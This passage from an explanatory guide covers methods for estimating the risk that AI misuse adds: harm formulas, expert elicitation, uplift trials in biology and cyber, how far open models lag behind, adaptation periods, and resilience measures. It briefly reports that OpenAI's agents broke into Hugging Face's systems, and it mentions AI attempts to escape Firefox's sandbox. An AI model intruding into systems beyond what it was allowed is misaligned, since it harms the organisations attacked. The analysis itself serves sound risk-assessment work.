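As with the links of a pathway, multiplying averages goes wrong if the factors depend on one another. Suppose that 75 of the 150 fraudsters are busy and skilled, with 30 attempts a year and a 14% success rate, while the other 75 make 10 attempts and succeed 2% of the time. The averages are still 20 attempts and 8%, but the number of successes is

75 × 30 × 0.14 + 75 × 10 × 0.02 = 330

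rather than 240, and the harm is $396 million rather than $288 million. The analyst can fix this example by averaging the success rate over attempts (330 out of 3,000, or 11%) instead of over fraudsters. Dependence can also make the true total lower. If AI attracts unskilled newcomers, the number of actors rises while their average success rate falls, so an analyst who assumes that everyone succeeds as often as an experienced criminal with AI will overestimate the harm.

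The formula also doesn't account for changes in behaviour. The $180 million estimate is based on fraudsters carrying on as before after the banks introduce their check, but some might give up and others might move to a bank that doesn't have it.

Finally, an average doesn't show how much of the harm comes from rare, extreme losses. Suppose that one successful fraud in 10,000 brings down a payment system and costs $5 billion, while the others cost $0.7 million each. The average damage is still $1.2 million. With 240 successes a year, losses are about $168 million in most years but exceed $5 billion in roughly one year in 42. Five years of records would have an 89% chance of containing no such disaster, and an analyst who relied on those records would report an expected harm of $168 million a year. An estimate is therefore more useful if it includes the chance of a loss above some chosen size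 as well as the average.

### SaferAI's estimate of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. The study comes mainly from SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. Its procedure is a useful model even for analysts who distrust its results.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a small firm's invoice payments to a state's best unit spying on a weapons manufacturer. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This saved work, but it means the nine aren't a representative sample of cybercrime.

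Next, they estimated the baseline from incident data, surveys and case studies, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. For ransomware (criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) against small and medium-sized firms, the calculation was

10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the $0.8 million. The ransom adds only $165,000, because the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. These inputs are uncertain, and companies that publish ransomware figures disagree about the average payment by a factor of about four.

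The researchers therefore checked whether the result was believable. It implies that a ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. Across all the groups collecting ransoms, it implies a total of about $600 million a year. The company Chainalysis put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. Any analyst can do this kind of check. It can't confirm each input, since two errors may cancel out, but an implied total of $50 billion would have revealed a serious error.

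The third task was to link these factors to what AI can do, using two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench contains puzzle-like security exercises, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues described an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could solve, and asked what each factor would be if attackers had a system that good. They did this for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve every task. The second case may be more relevant now, after another year of progress. Some factors are only loosely related to what the benchmarks test. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the estimates of how AI would help criminals obtain a ransom are based on Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption.

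#### Asking the experts

The researchers used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgements from people who know the subject, because no data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately before and after a discussion so that one confident speaker is less likely to determine everyone's estimate.

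An expert can think highly of an AI system and still expect little uplift. Some experts in the discussion argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade isn't technical. Newcomers need a reputation, and one well-known gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without joining a gang, particularly in countries where the law is weak.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may partly be because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities have no upper limit. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

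Elicitation is also slow. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the nine experts covered only one, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. When tested on the scenario the human experts had covered, the simulated experts gave probabilities that were within 6% of the human ones on average, but quantities that were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group's estimates were more accurate.

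#### Combining the estimates

The last step was a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which turns many uncertain inputs into a range of possible results. The computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many thousands of times. Using one expert for each draw preserved some of the dependence between factors, because a person who expects many attackers may also expect them to do more damage.

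For ransomware against smaller firms with 2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely value of $103 million a year, and 90% of the draws fell between about $9 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

AI may have added risk even though the $103 million is almost the same as the $102 million baseline. Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing means, and the mean lies well above the most likely value when a few very large values are possible. With the human experts' estimates, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the draws.

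The table gives the direction of the results for the AI of 2025, all from simulated experts.

| Attacker | Attack | Chance of success | Total yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Diverting invoice payments | Higher | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| Small group | Data theft and extortion | Not higher | Higher |
| Small group | Stealing and selling login details | Higher | Higher |
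| Criminal syndicate | Knocking services offline | Higher | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, smaller firms | Higher | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, large firms | Higher | Lower |
| Leading state-level unit | Disrupting a regional power company | Higher | Higher |
| Leading state-level unit | Disrupting a major power company | Higher | Higher |
| A leading state's best unit | Espionage | Not higher | Lower |

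AI therefore raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated harm from data theft rose because the simulated experts expected more attacks, even though each attack was no more likely to succeed.

The two decreases are surprising, and the researchers offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean by itself. For quantities, the study calculates the mean as

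(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a baseline runs from 10 to 300 and 20 is the most likely value, the mean is 65. If a simulated expert keeps the 20 but gives a range from 10 to 60, the mean is 25. AI then seems to have cut the quantity by more than half, but the best guess hasn't changed, so it would be unwise to conclude from the lower mean that AI makes espionage less harmful.

Murray and colleagues also divided the change in each scenario among the four factors. Since the factors multiply, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its multiplier. In the invented fraud example, extra attempts account for ln 2 / ln 5.76, or 40%, of the change, the success rate for 27%, the number of actors for 23% and the damage for 10%. In the study's own scenarios, no factor was consistently the most important, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. The simulated experts'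 stated reason was that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the US cybersecurity agency's more recent account of attackers who use AI to work faster and reach more organisations.

The researchers suggest using the results to set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. Even the order of priorities needs care, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

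### Why ability is not uplift

The formula requires an estimate of what people can achieve with AI that they couldn't achieve before, but most tests measure what the AI system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two studies from February 2026 suggest that how closely a beginner with o3 can match a virologist depends on whether the work takes place on a computer or at a laboratory bench.

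Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some novices had AI models and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. That comparison may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which means that many novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

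*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

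Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to tell whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. The researchers chose the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

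Other results point to a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

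An analyst could use 1.42 as a provisional multiplier for a novice's chance of success at one laboratory task, but not as a multiplier for the risk of an epidemic. The trial didn't test whether people could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and it can't show whether AI would lead more people to try. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The models tested are now well over a year old.

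Even if AI helps novices a lot, the final risk may not rise by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The smaller increase makes sense if much of the risk comes from trained people or accidents, or if novices would still fail at some other step.

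#### Cyber evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 cyber evaluations test AI systems that act by themselves in simulated environments, so the results don't depend on how well a novice follows instructions. These tests are closer to a real attack than a biology quiz is to laboratory work, because an AI agent can carry out digital steps itself. A high success rate is therefore good evidence that the ability exists, and a better guide to what attackers could do than the same score in biology would be.

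Uplift depends on what the attacker could do without AI, as well as on the success rate in a simulation. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of simulated attacks. An amateur who would have succeeded 1% of the time becomes thirty times as likely to succeed. A skilled gang that already succeeds 30% of the time gains nothing per attempt, though it may be able to afford many more attempts with the same money. Real targets may also have staff watching for intruders, and the simulation can't be used to predict how many criminals will obtain the system or what they will choose to attack. Investigators' records of real incidents are better evidence for those factors.

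Cybersecurity has even less evidence about the people who use AI than biology, where a randomised trial had far too few successes. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one skilled IT professional who was new to security contests, and concluded that AI may help beginners get started. Because the study followed only one person, it can suggest how AI helps but can't show how much it helps beginners in general.

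Better trials will take time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that approval, experiments and interpretation can take weeks to months, while AI systems keep changing. It proposes studying how people of different ages and backgrounds work with AI, because that knowledge may still be useful after the tested model is out of date.

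### Scenarios and Bayesian networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare two ways of organising estimates of the risk that AI adds. In the scenario-based approach, the analyst chooses specific scenarios and estimates the likelihood and harm of each. The other approach would use a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. Jackson and colleagues consider the strengths of the two approaches complementary.

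A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain events or quantities, with arrows from each one to those that depend on it. Each item has a set of probabilities for every combination of values of the items that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one item, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

Suppose that 20% of criminal groups have a capable AI tool. Groups with the tool succeed in 8% of their attacks and the others in 5%, so before seeing any evidence about a particular group, the analyst expects a success rate of 5.6%. Investigators then find that the group moved through a victim's network unusually fast, which 60% of groups with the tool do and only 10% of those without it. The probability that this group has the tool becomes

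(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

and the expected success rate of its next attack rises to 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 5%, or 6.8%. The four-factor formula has no place for this kind of evidence unless the analyst re-estimates the success rate by hand.

A network can also include a common cause. If a new model makes phishing, ransomware and espionage easier, one item can point to all three, while separate scenarios treat them as unrelated. The disadvantage is that a network can need many estimates. An item that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is already difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, and someone who has to supply 1,024 will probably start guessing.

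Scenarios are easier to explain and criticise, because a police officer can dispute an estimate of "200 attacks a year" without learning new mathematics. But the total omits harm from scenarios that nobody included, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine scenarios can't show how total cyber risk will change.

The SaferAI study combines the two approaches by representing each scenario as a small Bayesian network. The researchers simplified these networks to limit the number of questions for experts, so analysts can use them to estimate an attack's overall chance of success but not to answer every question about how its steps are related. For a first analysis, scenarios and the four-factor formula are usually enough. A network is worth the effort when one cause affects several scenarios, or when new evidence arrives often enough to make updating useful.

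Either method works best when analysts can list most of the ways things might go wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers could do this for nuclear reactors, but that general-purpose AI is used in far more open-ended settings. There is still no agreement on the best method, even though some laws and codes now call for AI developers to model risks.

### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

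Critics of such estimates worry that numbers create false confidence. A minister who reads "$288 million" may not ask where the 8% came from, and a figure made by multiplying four guesses is still a guess. Experts can also be wrong by a wide margin. Before the biology trial's results were known, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Novices did much worse than predicted both with and without AI.

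Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which is harder when one person says "high risk" and another says "moderate". They add that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods. A decision to release a model also implies a view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. The forecasts for the biology trial partly support this reply, since people could see how far off they were only because they had given figures. The Forecasting Research Institute found that predictions about biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, although this doesn't mean the predictions became more accurate.

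The reply is a convincing argument for making estimates, but people can still misuse them. A newspaper that quotes a striking figure won't include a warning from the middle of a long report. The analyst should put the range in the same sentence as the figure and say which inputs are data and which are judgements.

It also helps to calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision. In the fraud example, the banks' check saves an estimated $108 million a year. If it costs $20 million, it is worth having unless that estimate is more than 5.4 times too high. A plausible range of $60 million to $200 million would still support the check. A range as wide as the one for ransomware might not settle the question, and the money for another round of estimates might be better spent on measuring how often the fraud succeeds.

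## How to account for defence, slow adoption and time to adapt

Defenders respond to new threats, often with the same AI systems that attackers use. The seventh step of the analysis is to work out what defenders can do and how soon, then adjust the estimate of added risk. For example, a ransomware gang could use a model to find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's booking system, but the hospital's supplier could use the same model to find and fix the flaw first.

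### Who gains from the same ability

Whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more depends on who gets it first, who can act on it faster, and whether defenders can distribute a fix. The table gives judgements about late 2026, not measurements.

| | Software flaws | Persuasion | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it first | Developers of closed models and the partners they choose | Almost anyone, since small open models can learn to persuade well | Developers of closed models, though some specialised tools are open |
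| Who acts faster | Often attackers, unless the software updates itself | Persuaders | Neither side is fast, because both need physical work |
| Can defenders distribute a fix? | Yes, to everyone who installs it | Not to people, but a platform can change its rules for all users | Slowly for vaccines, quickly for masks already in storage |

In software, defenders can read their own code, and one patch protects every user who installs it. But attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw. A report from October 2026, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes a test of this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. A published fix can therefore leave users less safe until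 they receive the update. Anthropic similarly warns that people who haven't yet installed a patch face a much larger threat than before.

Defenders can't fix voters' susceptibility to persuasion the way they can patch software. Warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants in the experiments described earlier, and a platform can limit a persuader only on its own service. The effects of a single conversation mostly fade within months, which helps unless the conversation happens shortly before an election.

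In biology, AI might help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Restricting the AI tools is also difficult. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models works, but that further training may undo it. Further training can't undo defences outside the AI system, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order.

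### The adaptation period

The *adaptation period* is the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls it an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare defences.

The time to adapt runs out because a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

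Toner concludes that policies aimed at the most advanced systems are easier to enforce over time than policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Only a few organisations can build the most advanced systems at any time, so a government can keep track of them. A rule against any model that could help a novice attack a power grid would have to cover more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. She thinks trying to enforce such a rule indefinitely would fail and require very invasive surveillance.

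She suggests two ways to lengthen the period. Developers can delay the release of open models for a limited time, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts before they appear. She wrote in 2025 that the period had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. The laboratory trial described in the previous section later found no clear benefit to novices from that year's models, so her warning may have been early. Acting on an early warning does little harm if the response is to screen DNA orders, which also helps against people who don't use AI.

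The time to adapt could also be much shorter than expected. Toner notes that someone might discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would give defenders almost no warning. She limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that people can no longer control.

### How far open models trail

Analysts often estimate the adaptation period from how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, as measured by an index that combines many tests.

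For cyber abilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 16 October, Epoch AI published a newer estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

| What the test covers | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
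| Cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's figures show the gap on cyber tasks narrowing. Epoch AI's later estimate isn't evidence that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

The 4-to-7-month lag also covers a wide range of results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that simulation than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders, so it lagged by more than seven months on that test. AISI gives the simulations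 less weight because it has only a few of them.

A single benchmark can show no lag. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It trailed both companies' models on a test of developing attacks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis adds that private tests might overstate the lag, because some companies that host open models may run them in a degraded form.

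Past lags may not predict the next one either. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its July result doesn't show how soon open models will match them. Also in July, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model due for open release, was significantly below the most recent leaders.

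When an ability becomes available in open models, it may also become much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price may well make more attacks worthwhile.

### An invented timeline

Suppose that a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out in month 0, an open model matches it in month 5, and repairs to the software at risk take 8 months. If the repairs start at once, attackers have 3 months in which the ability is freely available and the repairs are unfinished. In general,

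months exposed = month repairs start + months repairs take − month of wide availability

or zero if the result is negative. Giving defenders the model two months before its release means that repairs start in month −2 and finish in month 6, which leaves one month exposed.

| Case | Repairs start | Repairs take | Widely available | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Month 0 | 8 months | Month 5 | 3 |
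| Early access for defenders | Month −2 | 8 months | Month 5 | 1 |
| Thieves leak the model | Month 0 | 8 months | Month 2 | 6 |
| Early access, then the same theft | Month −2 | 8 months | Month 2 | 4 |
| Slower repairs | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 5 | 7 |
| Early access, but a partner leaks the model | Month −2 | 8 months | Month −1 | 7 |

The last row, where the model leaks, is worse than giving nobody early access. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. A developer can reduce this risk by letting partners use the model on its own servers instead of sending them a copy.

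Counting months can understate the value of an early start. If 1,000 hospitals finish their repairs at a steady rate over the 8 months, 375 are still vulnerable in month 5. That number falls to zero by month 8, and the exposure between those months adds up to about 560 hospital-months. With early access, only 125 are vulnerable in month 5 and the total is about 60, a ninth as much. Real repairs are rarely so steady, and the hospitals that finish last are often the ones least able to cope with an attack.

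The starting case also assumes that defenders begin on the first day. A hospital that needs two months to approve the budget loses the benefit of two months' early access.

To adjust a risk estimate, the analyst applies the higher risk to the exposed months and the reduced risk to the rest. In the fraud example from the previous section, AI added $238 million a year before the banks introduced their check and $130 million afterwards. In the first year of wide availability, three exposed months and nine protected ones give

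238 × 3/12 + 130 × 9/12 = $157 million

With only one exposed month, the total is $139 million. Early access saves $18 million, but most of the added harm remains because the check is only partly effective. In this case, making the check more effective would reduce harm more than making it faster.

### The argument that adoption is slow

Many people expect society to have far longer than five months. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing an AI method, developing products, and changing how people and organisations work. They expect the last stage to take decades. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they made factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

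"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on methods that were decades old.

The 2026 data partly contradict the view that AI adoption is slow. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population uses AI, although the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

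These figures measure how many people use AI, but not how much they depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection about an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or about 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. That survey is now old, and a count of weekly users can't update its estimate of hours. A better test would repeat the question about hours, or record how many important decisions an organisation makes without a person checking them. So far, the evidence contradicts the idea that people are slow to try AI, but doesn't settle whether institutions are slow to rely on it.

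Some organisations can change quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the browser's developers built a system in which AI looks for flaws and tests whether they are real. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. It had advantages that most organisations lack, including its own code, existing software for automated tests and over 100 people who contributed code to the effort.

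Slow adoption gives people time to notice gradual harms, such as a profession losing its skills, but it also delays defence. A hospital that takes years to adopt new technology will also take years to adopt better security. An analyst shouldn't count slow adoption as protection against misuse without checking whether attackers or defenders are slow to adopt.

### Attackers who need no approval

Criminals can start using a new model without waiting for institutional approval. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. In the same article, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends openness. His company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.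 But Hugging Face is an AI company, and a village clinic couldn't easily have done the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the objection about approval. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say their argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to build resilience. They add that attackers also face practical limits, such as the materials and hands-on skill needed for a biological attack.

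This reply is strongest in biology. It is weaker for cyberattacks because an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. Even so, attackers often still have to exploit several flaws to get through multiple layers of protection. In persuasion, the main limit is getting people's attention, and a scammer with a stolen contact list may already have it.

#### Whether resilience should come before restriction

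Narayanan and Kapoor define *resilience* as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They would invest in resilience before restricting which models companies may release, because a ban is a single barrier that one cheaper training method could defeat. They also object that bans tend to expand and burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s, for example, the US government restricted encryption software, and that software later made online banking possible.

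Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have long worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, yet they mostly helped defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites. The precedent is encouraging, but some AI agents can now plan an attack and carry it out, which the older tools couldn't do.

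The follow-up also acknowledges a serious problem with putting resilience first, which is that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of this. In the timeline, restriction delays wide availability and resilience shortens the repairs. If repairs would take three years, even a six-month delay leaves most of the gap, but if they would take eight months, a three-month delay closes it. The two approaches work well together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access might help in the short run.

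### Forms of resilience and the evidence for them

Bernardi and colleagues use the word *adaptation* for measures that reduce harm without changing which AI abilities exist or who has them. They distinguish three kinds. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or more costly, *defence* stops the use from causing its first harm, and *remedy* limits the damage after that. If criminals want to trick hospital staff into revealing passwords, the hospital can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), require a second approval to open sensitive files (defence), and keep backups so it can continue treating patients (remedy).

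The framework is useful for finding gaps, such as a plan that consists only of defences and includes no response if one fails. It isn't evidence that any measure works, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples. They recommend a repeated cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, and checks whether those responses helped. That check is missing for most of the measures below.

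#### Early access for defenders

Early access gives defenders time to adapt, though strictly it isn't adaptation in this sense, because it controls who gets an ability. It also has the best evidence. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April and credits Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, with finding 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. Criminals could not necessarily have used all 180, because Mozilla rates bugs without building attacks, and one bug is usually not enough to take over the browser.

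Elsewhere, fixes have lagged behind discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) says that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the difficulty is now in checking, reporting and fixing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count that, by 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%).

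In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it strange that developers had patched so few of the reported flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details that would let outsiders check its claims. The number may be low partly because the reports were recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But it also fits what the overloaded volunteers described earlier experienced. Early access seems to work when the recipient has enough staff, so an AI developer that offers a model to small projects should probably offer money or engineers too. Nobody has yet shown that early access reduced the number of successful attacks.

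The length of the head start also matters. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the open release by two weeks. In the invented timeline, that delay would reduce the exposure from 3 months to 2.5.

#### Redundancy

Redundancy means having another way to do the job, such as a hospital's backup generator. It is weaker when the systems share an AI model, because a fault in the model can stop them all at once. If each of two systems is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of each system's downtime comes from a model they share, both are down at least 0.2% of the time, which is twenty times as much. Buying from two suppliers therefore protects much less if both use the same AI model.

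Layers of security also help, because an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. Mozilla has direct evidence of this. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages, by altering certain shared objects, so the developers locked those objects by default. They later read the records of the AI's attempts and found that it had often tried the same route and failed. The developers didn't need to know which flaw the AI would find for this protection to work.

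#### Manual fallback

A manual fallback lets people continue without the AI system, but usually more slowly, and managers need to know by how much. A clinic that sees 200 patients a day with AI and 80 without it will have 360 people waiting after a three-day failure. It should decide in advance which 80 to see first, and keep the paper forms where staff can get them without logging in.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend drills for restarting power grids and repairing damaged systems. There is little evidence on how well such fallbacks work for AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* (2025) lists overreliance on AI in energy, supply chains and telecommunications among its team's first four research priorities, but it presents a plan, not results. The circuit breakers described earlier are a related remedy for financial markets.

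#### Practice without AI

A fallback also needs people who still have the skill. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to practise without AI, but it didn't test whether practice prevents the decline.

If AI raises the detection rate for growths from 28% to 34%, doing one procedure in twenty without it lowers the average detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Patients may reasonably object to being examined without AI, so a hospital could use recordings of past examinations instead. It would then have to check that success with recordings carries over to real patients.

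#### Identity checks

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require proof that a new user is human. This is avoidance, because it makes large numbers of fake accounts harder to create. It doesn't stop a real person from posting AI-written text. The check would probably keep casual troublemakers from creating fake accounts, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded campaign, because people can sell or rent verified accounts. If renting one costs $5, an operator who wants forty apparent residents to oppose a bypass needs only $200.

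Checking identity documents reduces privacy for everyone who signs up. A platform that stores passport scans alongside usernames has a list of who wrote what, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. For someone writing anonymously about an abusive partner, that may be a greater danger than fake accounts. People without documents may lose access. A separate organisation could confirm that a user is a real person without giving the platform a name, which is safer if the organisation keeps no record linking the person to the account. Before recommending an identity check, an analyst should ask how many fake accounts it would prevent, what information it would store, and whether limiting how often new accounts can post would work nearly as well.

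## How to turn the analysis into decisions and judge whether it is adequate

It is better to set the risk threshold for action before seeing the results of the analysis, because people who already know the results can pick a threshold that suits them. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares thresholds to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. The exact threshold is partly arbitrary, but it lets people know when to act.

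### Three kinds of threshold

An *ability threshold* requires action once a system can do a specified task. OpenAI uses such thresholds for cybersecurity. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* rates a model "High" if it can attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A model is "Critical" if it can develop such attacks against many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

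If a threshold is based on ability, a developer can test for that ability before release, without guessing how many criminals will use it. But ability is only one part of risk, so a model just below the threshold could do more harm than one above it if far more people can use the weaker model or its likely targets are badly defended.

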